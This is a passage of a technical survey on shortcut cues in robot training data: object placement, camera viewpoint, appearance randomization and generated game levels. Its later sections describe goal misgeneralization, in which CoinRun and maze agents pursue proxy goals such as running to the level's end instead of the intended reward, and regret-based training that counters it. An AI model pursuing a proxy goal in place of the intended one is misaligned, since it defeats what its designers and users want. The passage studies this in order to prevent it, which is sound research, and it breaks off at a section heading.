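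The π0.5 result is also limited because the team froze the model's vision encoder (which turns images into features) and language model, and trained only the part that produces actions. The components that could link a name to a place in the image were therefore never adapted to the simulator. The study also covers only two models and one skill, and it tests π0.5 only in the two hardest settings.

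### Removing a cue and learning to use the goal

Under full random placement, a policy needs both the scene and the instruction to reach a low training loss, but training may not find a policy that uses both. In this setting, SmolVLA could no longer rely on the region cue and learned little to replace it.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* suggests why the replacement is hard to learn. A demonstration with $T$ frames contains $T$ images and $T$ actions but only one instruction, so the data contain far more examples of how to move than of what words mean. In the largest dataset of Emukpere and colleagues, 5 million time steps share five instructions. Random placement varies where the objects are without adding any new names.

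### Policies that do find the named object

In *GraspVLA*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA for grasping on 10 million generated demonstrations. Their generator picks random objects from 10,680 models in 240 categories and drops them in random poses into a 40 × 50 cm area, slightly larger than the full random area above. It also varies the table height and the robot's starting pose.

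They then tested the policy on a real arm, without any real demonstrations, and trained four other policies on the same generated data for comparison. Each figure below comes from 30 trials with objects from the training categories.

| Policy | Basic test | Five extra objects on the table |
|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 93% | 93% |
| π0, without earlier robot training | 80% | 87% |
| π0, with earlier robot training | 67% | 60% |
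| OpenVLA | 20% | 0% |
| Octo | 17% | 0% |

Each trial allowed three attempts. A robot that chose among six objects at random each time would pick the right one at least once in about 42% of trials, so 60% is weak evidence of selection, but 93% is strong evidence. OpenVLA and Octo never succeeded among distractors in the same random layouts. Both had also done poorly in the basic test, so these failures again don't separate poor control from poor selection. OpenVLA also had only one camera, and GraspVLA's success fell to 60% with a single camera.

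GraspVLA's language model outputs a box around the named object in the image, then a grasp pose, before the action part produces a movement. The language model is also trained to predict boxes on web images, which are labelled with boxes but no actions. A version that treated the web images as a separate training task succeeded in 67% of basic trials. Predicting the box as a step before the action raised this to 80%, and adding the grasp pose raised it to 93%. For objects absent from the robot data, the rates were 53%, 77% and 93%.

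Deng and colleagues built a harder test with objects all over the table and some stacked on others. Misidentified objects in dense clutter accounted for 27% of the failures in this test. The researchers attribute these errors to having too few densely cluttered scenes in training.

The policies in *MolmoB0T* also learned from generated scenes alone, with 1.7 million demonstrations in 94,000 environments. The generator samples the objects' starting poses and rejects those that collide or lie out of reach. An image-text matching network then scores each candidate name for the target against every object on the surface, and the generator keeps a name only if it fits the target clearly better than it fits the other objects. Without this check, some instructions would fit two objects, and the policy would get no useful practice at telling them apart.

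In one real-world test, a blue mug, a copper mug and a timer stood together, and the robot had to put one of them on a tray or in a box. The main policy completed 16 of 18 trials. Choosing the object and destination at random would complete about 3. A policy with the architecture of π0, trained on the same data, completed 11, and a version of π0.5 trained on real demonstrations completed 2. In fuller scenes, the main policy succeeded in all six trials on a cluttered bed but in none of six on a kitchen table with every object set out.

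### What the successful policies had in common

These projects differ from the placement ladder in several ways at once.

| | Emukpere and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | *MolmoB0T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Up to 100,000 | 10 million | 1.7 million |
| Object models to pick up | 5 | 10,680 | About 11,400 |
| Examples processed in training | 3.8 million | About 46 million | At least 205 million |
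| Frozen parts | Vision encoder and language model (π0.5) | Vision encoder | Vision encoder |
| Model predicts the target's location | No | Yes | No |

All three projects used a frozen vision encoder, so it cannot explain the difference between success and failure. The frozen language model is a better candidate, but *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against it as a full explanation. In a simulated pick-and-place benchmark that randomizes layouts, camera positions and instructions, one of the paper's policies succeeded in 90% of tests with familiar objects, even though the action part's training signal did not reach the vision-language model.

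The main method trains the action part of the model in two stages. The first stage uses images and actions but no instructions, so the action part learns which movements a scene allows. The second stage adds the instructions, so it learns which of those movements to make. The first stage deliberately trains a policy that ignores its goal, which would make little sense if the layouts revealed the task. The table shows how the training method affected success in random layouts.

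| Training method | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84% | 70% |
| One stage, all parts trained together | 88% | 56% |
| One stage, vision-language model shielded | 90% | 58% |
| Two stages, vision-language model shielded | 96% | 74% |
| Two stages, all parts trained together | 98% | 84% |

Every method in the table worked fairly well on familiar objects. The two-stage method mattered more for objects the policy had not seen in training. The best version averaged only 27% on LIBERO-PRO, where the training demonstrations keep each task in nearly the same layout. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of layout alone, but it suggests that a better training method cannot make up for demonstrations that never require the robot to look at the scene.

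Longer training and a larger vocabulary are the other likely causes. A policy can treat each name as an arbitrary code when there are only five objects, but with thousands it gains more from a general way of matching words to what it sees. In *MolmoB0T*, grasping also improved steadily as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000, in runs that processed about 12 million examples. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on the placement ladder, so their separate effects are unknown.

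Explicit practice at locating objects appears to help too. *InternVLA-M1* (2025) combines 244,000 generated pick-and-place episodes in random layouts with 2.3 million examples of spatial tasks, such as marking a named object in an image. On two simulated robots, its success rate was 14.6% and 17% higher than that of a version without the spatial guidance.

### Choosing a placement range

A designer can widen the range in steps, as the ladder does, but should keep the number of demonstrations and passes through the data the same at each step. The steps should also make the objects' regions overlap, because separate regions reveal roughly where the target is, however large they are. If reach stays high while success falls, the robot needs to grasp more precisely. A sharp drop in reach once the regions overlap suggests that the robot was probably relying on separate regions to find the target.

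Randomly drawn positions can leave parts of the table thinly covered, especially in small real datasets. *PosA-VLA* (2025) avoids this by dividing the table into a 5 × 5 grid. Operators record eight grasps of each target object around the centre of every cell, or 200 per object. Each object appears equally often in every cell, so its name does not predict its cell.

Each step also needs a baseline test with a single object. If the robot fails it, the designer should improve the robot's motor control before blaming how it handles instructions. But success does not show that the robot uses its goal. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) put one object on a table and gave fine-tuned VLAs instructions that did not always match it. The policies grasped the object almost regardless of what the instruction named.

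To test whether a policy has memorised where objects appear, the designer can keep some pairings of object and location out of training. A single cell is too small, because its neighbours are familiar and the policy may be able to stretch a remembered movement by up to 20 cm. Holding out a block of adjacent cells, different for each object, is a stronger test. But the policy can then learn from an object's name where that object will not be. Holding out two fifths of the table for each object provides 0.74 bits of information about its location, and holding out one fifth provides 0.32. The held-out share should therefore be small, and the deployed policy should train on the whole table.

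## Varying appearance and camera view

Besides placing objects at random, most generators use domain randomization to change how the scene looks. The technique is older than VLAs and was invented for a different purpose.

### From simulation to real robots

Networks trained on simulated images often fail on real ones because the two look different. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, proposed varying the rendering so much that the real world would look like one more variation. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

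OpenAI later automated the choice of what to randomize and how widely. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that generates randomized environments of steadily increasing difficulty. A robot hand with models trained only in simulation then solved a real cube. Both projects aimed at transfer to real hardware, not at making an agent use its goal input.

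Robot data generators still use the technique for transfer and robustness. *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark built on LIBERO, draws on 950 scene textures, changes the colour and direction of the light, and moves the camera up to twice as far from the scene. It used the same pipeline to produce a training set of more than 20,000 trajectories. The training set leaves out changes to the target's position because automatically generated movements for them were unreliable. A robot can therefore still recall where the target stands, even though the appearance of each task varies.

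Other projects alter recorded images. In NVIDIA's course page *Sim-to-Real Strategy 3*, students augment a dataset with the company's Cosmos models and compare the resulting policy with ones trained on other data. *OXE-AugE* adds different arms and grippers to Open X-Embodiment, expanding the dataset to 4.4 million trajectories. Fine-tuning on this data raised the success of OpenVLA and π0 by 24% to 45% on unfamiliar robot-gripper combinations.

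### The cues that random appearance removes

Write $E$ for the appearance of a scene, including the camera view. The information that layout and appearance together give about the task has two parts:

$$I(T;L,E)=I(T;L)+I(T;E\mid L).$$

The first part is what the layout reveals, and the second is what the appearance adds once the layout is known. If the generator draws $E$ independently of the layout and the task, the second part becomes zero and the first stays the same.

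If each of the two tables has only its usual request, the table's appearance gives one bit of information about the request. Randomizing the tablecloths removes that bit if the cloth is the only difference between the tables, but removes none of it if the objects are also arranged differently. RoboTwin resembles the second case, since a classifier could still identify nearly every task after randomization.

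According to *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021), randomizing a property during training encourages a network to disregard that property if the correct answer doesn't depend on it. The network's reliance on other cues can remain or even increase. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that background augmentation and style transfer, two ways of varying images, can reduce one shortcut in image classifiers and amplify another.

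A policy can handle new appearances well and still ignore its instruction. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) list results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that sees only the main camera. It succeeded in 93.6% of episodes with changed backgrounds and 95.3% of ordinary ones. In the gripper test by Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual target in all 100 episodes, whatever the instruction named.

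### Crossing viewpoints and positions

Camera position becomes a cue when it is correlated with the task. Xing and colleagues studied this in LIBERO-Spatial, whose ten tasks differ in the bowl's starting position. They removed the second bowl, rendered each task's 50 recorded demonstrations from four random viewpoints, and divided the data into two sub-datasets, each with a different range of viewpoints and a different set of bowl positions. In the test, they swapped the pairings of viewpoints and bowl positions.

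The experiment tests whether a policy uses the viewpoint in place of the bowl's position. Because only one bowl is in view, a policy could pass by looking for the bowl and ignoring the instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the policy needs the instruction.

The team varied four properties of the training data:

- the width of the viewpoint range within each sub-dataset
- the distance between the centres of the two ranges
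- the number of bowl positions in each sub-dataset, from one to five
- whether the two sets of positions lay apart or intermingled

They tested Diffusion Policy (which receives images but no language), MiniVLA (a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters), and π0. They trained the first two from scratch and started π0 from its pretrained weights.

More variety within the sub-datasets and less distance between them reduced the shortcut in all three models, except that adding bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of language input. Each model went from complete failure on crossed pairings to at least some success. The shortcut weakened before success appeared, so a policy can stop following the viewpoint before it has learned to do the task from that viewpoint.

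These results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its typical size, because Xing and colleagues picked the viewpoints to find the range in which behaviour changes and used different settings for each model. The test viewpoints also stayed fixed while the training ranges widened. This brought each task's training views closer to the test view, so part of the gain may have come from the test image being more familiar. As long as the two training ranges didn't overlap, widening them only weakened the cue.

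### Why the distance between viewpoints matters

Mutual information does not depend on how far apart two viewpoints are. To explain the effect of distance, Xing and colleagues analyse a linear model that predicts the action $y$ from a relevant factor $u$, such as the bowl's position, and an irrelevant one $v$, such as the viewpoint:

$$\hat y=\omega_1u+\omega_2v+b.$$

If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its factor and the action. Doubling the distance between the two groups of viewpoints roughly doubles the covariance between $v$ and the action, so the model learns to use the viewpoint sooner.

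Suppose, for example, that the two sub-datasets have one position and one viewpoint each, that their correct actions are $-1$ and $+1$, and that they differ three times as much in viewpoint as in position. Position and viewpoint always change together in training, so many pairs of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares. With these weights, viewpoint accounts for nine tenths of the difference between the actions and position for one tenth. If the test combines the position whose correct action is $+1$ with the other viewpoint, the model outputs $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, close to the wrong action. If the sub-datasets differed equally in position and viewpoint, it would output 0, midway between the two actions.

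By this argument, moving the two sets of bowl positions closer together should strengthen the viewpoint shortcut. Xing and colleagues found that doing so weakened the shortcut, so the linear model explains only part of their results. Their advice to tolerate larger differences in relevant factors between sub-datasets rests mainly on this argument and needs more testing.

### When more viewpoints make things worse

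In another experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on crossed pairings fell to zero, even though the test positions and viewpoints were the same as before. *The Moving Eye* (2026) likewise warns that increasing viewpoint diversity alone can still induce shortcuts.

Counting bits shows the difference between this kind of variety and the useful kind.

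| Training viewpoints | Bits the viewpoint reveals about the task | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with five tasks each | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 10, with one task each | 3.32 | 0 |
| 10, with every task filmed from each | 0 | 3.32 |

The second and third rows have the same number of viewpoints, and a designer who measured only image variety could not tell them apart.

### Bridge data on a real robot

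Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the camera shortcut they had produced in a real robot. A tissue bag and a snack bag were both on the table in every demonstration. The researchers used the left camera to film the robot moving the tissue bag 20 times and the right camera to film it moving the snack bag 20 times. They fine-tuned π0 on this data, then asked it to move each bag using the camera view paired with the other bag.

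One repair added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, filmed from both viewpoints. The second kept the same movements and used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from one image, to show each recording from the other camera's position.

People scored the shortcut degree in the table by watching videos of the trials. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly did the viewpoint's usual task, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

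| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success | 95% interval for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06–0.44 |
| With third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 | 0.51–0.91 |
| With synthesized viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.32–0.77 |

The intervals assume 20 trials per row. Xing and colleagues report 10 trials per condition, but 10 trials can't produce a success rate of 0.75, so the figures probably combine the two crossed pairings. The gain from the third object is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from synthesized views is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the difference between the two repairs is well within it.

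The scoring also adds uncertainty. Xing and colleagues don't report how well evaluators agreed or whether evaluators knew which model they were watching. A score of 0.6 could mean that the robot clearly followed the viewpoint in 12 of 20 trials, or that it did so in fewer trials and hesitated in several others. Recording which object the gripper first closes on, as Zhang and colleagues did, would require less judgement.

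Adding the third object worked even though the two original tasks kept their cameras. As with the cup in the earlier example, the camera would still provide 0.5 bits of information about the task if the third task made up half of each camera's episodes. But the left camera now recorded two tasks, so a policy could no longer identify the task from the viewpoint alone. If the scene did not identify the third task, a policy that ignored the instruction would now lack up to 1 bit of information about the task, whereas before it lacked none. A policy that learned to use the instruction to choose between these tasks could then use it for the snack bag as well.

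Both quantities depend on the third task's share of the episodes, $q$. The camera reveals $1-q$ bits about the task, and the doubt that remains after seeing the camera's view is

$$H(T\mid \text{camera})=-q\log_2q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

The uncertainty is largest at $q=0.5$ and falls to 0.47 bits at $q=0.9$. A single bridge task should therefore not crowd out the others, and several bridge tasks are better than one. The experiment doesn't test this. It also gave the policy more demonstrations than the original had, which may explain part of the gain.

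### Synthesized views can carry a new cue

Synthesized views show both tasks from both cameras, so the viewpoint alone no longer reveals the task. But if the network can tell generated images from real ones, the combination of viewpoint and image type still does:

| Task | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue bag | Real image | Generated image |
| Snack bag | Generated image | Real image |

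Both tasks appear equally often in each camera view and in each image type, but every real image from the left camera comes from the tissue bag task. All the test images are real, so a policy that had learned this association would make the same mistake as before. This could explain the remaining shortcut degree of 0.15, though nobody has tested it. A designer could weaken the cue by passing the original view through the generator too, so that both views have similar flaws. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, also warn that naively mixing real and synthetic images can corrupt the learning signal.

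The quality of the generated views matters as well. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint averaged about 65% on four manipulation tasks from that viewpoint and 7.5% from random viewpoints. Adding views generated by an older method, VISTA, left the random-viewpoint average at 7.5%, while adding views from the paper's new method raised it to 40.5%. This test measures how well a policy performs from unfamiliar viewpoints, not whether it infers the task from the viewpoint.

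### Swapping objects between scenes

Xing and colleagues also edited the objects in recorded images. On the real robot, the banana always came with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon with the right camera and no tablecloth. Only one fruit was on the table in each demonstration. The editing had three steps:

1. Cut the target objects out of the first frame of every episode to build a library.
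2. Erase the target from each recorded image and fill in the background.
3. Paste a different object in the target's place, and put the original object back somewhere else as a distractor.

The movement stays correct because the new target is where the old one was. The team then put both fruits on the table and asked for each in the other's usual setting. The shortcut degree fell from 0.8 to 0.25. In SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates two real robot datasets, it fell from 1.0 to 0.68. The team measured this reduction rather than the task completion rate because their editing was simplified.

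The procedure allows another explanation for the lower score. With only two fruits, the swapped-in object in the banana's setting is always the watermelon, and only edited images show both fruits. A policy could learn to reach for the watermelon whenever it sees both fruits on the yellow cloth. That rule gives the right answer in the crossed test without using the instruction. A test that asks for the banana on the yellow cloth, with both fruits present, would reveal this shortcut. The designer could prevent this by making two edited versions of each scene, one for each request.

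### Training the network to disregard appearance

Kim and colleagues repeated the crossed LIBERO test with a method that changes what the network represents. They first altered the viewpoint, background, camera properties and image quality of clips from other robot datasets. One encoder learned to give nearly the same output for a clip under different appearances. A second encoder learned to give similar outputs for different clips with the same appearance, and an extra loss term discouraged overlap between the two. During training, the policy had to predict the first encoder's output for the next stretch of video. The full version also separated the policy's representation of the present scene from the appearance.

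| Policy | Altered clips in pretraining | Success on crossed pairings | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts ordinary video features | Yes | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts features trained to disregard appearance | Yes | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full version | Yes | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The second row matters most for designing training scenes because it shows that randomizing one dataset does not break a correlation in another. That policy had seen randomized appearances in pretraining, but it still used the viewpoint because the LIBERO data it was later trained on paired viewpoints with tasks.

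On a real robot, where target colour was correlated with viewpoint in training, the full version followed 80.2% of crossed instructions, compared with 29.7% for imitation alone, and had an observed shortcut degree of zero. A variant that used the present clip instead of the future one did about as well, at 83.3%, so removing the shortcut did not depend on predicting the future.

The method requires someone to name the factors to disregard and to produce altered versions of each clip. The altered versions keep the layout, so training does not push the encoder to discard it, and a layout that reveals the task will still do so. Kim and colleagues list object layouts, starting states and task frequencies among the biases their method does not cover.

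### Drawing every factor independently

Xing and colleagues' findings imply that, in both generated and recorded data, each factor should be randomized independently of the task, and sub-datasets should share its values. A generator can draw texture, lighting and camera view from the same distributions for every layout and task. In a laboratory, operators can record all tasks at each station, or at least some tasks at every station.

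Xing and colleagues advise holding a factor fixed if it is difficult to vary. If the camera moves whenever the operator changes tasks, the viewpoint can completely identify the task, and keeping the camera in one place for the whole dataset removes that cue. However, a policy trained with a fixed camera may fail from other viewpoints.

The factors must be independent of the task in combination as well as individually, as the generated views show. An audit should therefore record every random draw and compute its mutual information with the task, alone and together with the layout type and the other factors. In a contrast set, the generator can draw the appearance once for each scene and reuse it for every goal. Ji and colleagues switched randomization off to keep their paired images identical, but reusing one random draw would also keep them identical while still varying appearance between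 scenes.

Filtering scenes after sampling them can undo this independence, just as it can unbalance the tasks. For its training set, *LIBERO-Plus* adds random distractor objects to a scene, replays the recorded movement and keeps the episode only if it succeeds. Episodes in which a distractor blocks the arm's path are therefore likely to be dropped, so the gap in the remaining clutter can show where the arm is about to go.

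## Choosing how many generated levels break the usual pattern

The gap in the clutter is informative only if nearly every episode has one. Generated game levels are well suited to studying how many exceptions it takes to break such a pattern, because researchers can set the number exactly. The agents in these games usually receive no goal input and learn what to pursue from reward. The misleading cue is a position. If the reward is always in the same place, an agent can learn to go there and pay little attention to the object.

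### Thousands of levels with one regularity

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games. A generator sets each level's layout and artwork, and where and when things appear. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost all the games, agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap.

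One of the games, CoinRun, comes from an earlier paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018). The player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, but always puts the coin at the right end. In the 2018 experiments, agents still overfit noticeably with 16,000 training levels. The best agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels and saw about two million different ones, but the coin was on the right in all of them, so the direction to run never varied.

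Other Procgen games have regularities like CoinRun's. In Ninja the mushroom is at the end of the level, and in Climber the last platform always has a star. The 2018 paper includes a CoinRun variant with several coins scattered at random across the platforms, so a generator without the regularity was available from the start.

To find out what score is trivially achievable, the Procgen team trained a policy with its observations masked out. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of 10, so it reached the coin in about half the levels without seeing anything. This partial-input baseline doesn't isolate the position cue. A blind policy also scored 4 out of 10 in Maze, where the cheese can be anywhere, probably because some mazes are tiny.

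### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The team calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment as its example of the problem.

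Running to the end is a proxy goal that nobody intended but that earns nearly the same reward in training. The variety of levels didn't prevent the agents from learning this goal and even helped them pursue it, because agents trained on many levels learn to run and jump well enough to reach the wrong place reliably. Agents trained on only a few levels tend to memorize sequences of button presses, which fail in any new level.

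The team then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Changing just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. Changing a larger share reduced this failure further.

Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level in training missed it less often than this. The coin therefore had some influence on them, although too little to change where they usually went.

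Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't mainly pursuing it, but doesn't show whether the agent has learned to run right or to look for the end wall. To separate the two, the team made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference to them. Levels with a moved coin discourage both proxies, which is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance which one an agent will learn.

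### Moving the cheese a little way from the corner

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every maze. Agents trained on these mazes went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

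The share of exceptions cannot explain this. If the size is the side length of a square and the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, a region of size 2 already puts the cheese outside the exact corner in three quarters of levels. But the cheese is never more than a step or so away, so the agent can go to the corner first and look for it from there, which adds few steps. The robots that adjusted a remembered movement when an object had shifted by a few centimetres did something similar. A designer has to choose both how many levels break the pattern and how far they depart from it.

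### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give these experiments a mathematical form. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the return, the total discounted reward, that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$. Let $\tilde R$ be a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short:

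$$V^R(\tilde\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi}V^R(\pi;\theta)-C.$$

A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing for an agent that runs to the end, because the agent gets the coin on the way. A level with the coin on a side platform is distinguishing, although a particular agent may still pick up the coin by chance, since the definition requires only that at least one proxy-optimal policy does badly.

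The effective share of distinguishing levels can be lower than the share $\alpha$ that a generator draws. In the team's corner maze, for instance, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing. Every policy scores zero on those levels, so the agent cannot learn anything about the cheese from them.

### Why a small share can fail

Standard training aims to maximize average return over the generator's levels, but it stops at a policy within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best, where returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy everywhere. If a share $\beta$ of the levels after deployment is $C$-distinguishing, that policy's return after deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

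The proof bounds the average loss of a policy that is optimal for the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole range of the return, in distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, so the average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of training levels, and a policy scores 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. If the runner never reaches a moved coin by accident, the average scores are as follows.

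| Policy | Usual levels (98%) | Moved coin (2%) | Training average | Average if every coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

A training method that accepts any policy with a training score within 0.02 of the best could end with either policy, even though one succeeds every time in new levels and the other never does.

This is consistent with the benefit that Langosco and colleagues found at 2%. The theorem shows that a proxy-seeking policy can lie within the tolerance, but not that training will find it. It doesn't account for the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some solutions before others. Real training also has no fixed level of performance that counts as good enough, so each missed coin still pushes the policy towards looking for coins. The tolerance in those runs may also have been below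 0.02.

A near-optimal agent in the original CoinRun needs 50 to 500 steps per level, so the 200 million training steps would also contain between 8,000 and 80,000 episodes with a randomly placed coin. But that many episodes doesn't guarantee success. Standard training still failed in the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where a 1% share over 200 million steps gives at least 15,000 episodes from the distinguishing set. The 2% result is therefore specific to one game and one training setup, and is a poor default for others.

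The same arithmetic gives a rough lower limit on the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that loses $C$ in every distinguishing level has an average loss of $\alpha C$, so the share must exceed $\varepsilon/C$ to rule it out. If the runner hits half of the moved coins by accident, $C$ is 0.5, and a tolerance of 0.02 requires a share above 4%. Even then, a policy that fails in only some distinguishing levels can stay within the tolerance. With a 10% share, for example, a policy that loses everything in a tenth of these levels has an average loss of 0.01.

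### Judging a policy by its worst level

An alternative is to stop averaging over a fixed set of levels. The regret of a policy in a level is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax expected regret selects the policy with the smallest worst-case expected regret over all mixes of levels an opponent could choose. In the table above, the policy that runs to the end has an average regret of only 0.02, but an opponent would choose only levels with a moved coin, where its regret is 1.

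The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after deployment, for every distribution over the same set of levels. The argument has three steps:

1. If the policy can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels.
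3. The deployment levels are one such mix.

The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the result. The designer also doesn't have to know the proxy, because any proxy that does badly somewhere produces regret there. If the opponent's levels can fall short of the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the bound loosens to $\varepsilon+\eta$. With a tolerance of 0.02 and an $\eta$ of 0.3, a policy could lose as much as 0.32 on average.

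### How regret-based selection works

Actual training can only approximate this opponent. Researchers call the general approach unsupervised environment design, because a program adapts the levels to the agent as it learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one, robust Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of cycle:

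1. **Search.** The generator draws new levels. The current policy plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. Levels with high regret enter the buffer and push out those with low regret.
2. **Training.** The program draws levels from the buffer, favouring high regret. The policy trains on them, and the program updates their regret estimates.

The second version, ACCEL, adds an editing step after each training cycle. It makes 12 small random changes to the levels just used, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting position, and considers adding the edited levels to the buffer. One distinguishing level can therefore produce many similar ones, whereas PLR gets another only when the generator draws one.

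The two versions also need to estimate regret. The general-purpose estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return. For comparison, the team also used the exact value of the best possible return. In a simple maze, this is $0.999^{\,d-1}$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the cheese.

Selecting levels with low return instead of high regret doesn't work, because the lowest returns come from levels that nobody can solve. In a corner maze test of this method, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the buffer's levels for most training mixtures, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents then failed to learn even the usual levels. An unsolvable level has a true regret of zero, so selecting by accurate regret scores would exclude it.

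### The shares that training needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with plain domain randomization, here meaning drawing levels from a fixed mixture. They built three games in which a mouse moves through a random maze on a 13 × 13 grid. The share of the mixture drawn from the distinguishing set ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and they tested on 256 levels from that set.

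| Game | Usual levels | Distinguishing set | Share plain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third game, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. Keys are scarce in the usual levels, so an agent can do well by treating them as valuable in themselves. When there are more keys than chests, such an agent wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

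Below these shares, agents trained with plain randomization still did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner, took the dish or collected extra keys. Their low scores there came from pursuing the wrong goal, not from a general loss of skill.

The 1% figure for the dish game depends partly on how objects appear in the agent's input. The researchers repeated the dish in six input channels and showed the cheese in only one, to make the proxy easier to learn. When each had one channel, plain randomization was fairly robust even when a smaller share of levels broke the pattern.

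Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with a 0.1% share, plain randomization gradually stopped producing the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did not achieve in 1.5 billion steps what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing ones, and some learned it at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, avoiding goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the generator would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire corner-maze run, assuming one new level per parallel copy of the game in each search cycle. ACCEL's edits could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, so it had to build on those few.

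These gains require more computing time. Runs in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes with regret-based selection and 40 with plain randomization. The regret-based runs took longer because the program also plays levels it doesn't train on.

The team tested the policies in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. More advanced methods and higher shares of levels that break the usual pattern generally let the agent succeed with the cheese in more of these positions, but some policies still did badly for certain positions.

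### When the regret estimate is wrong

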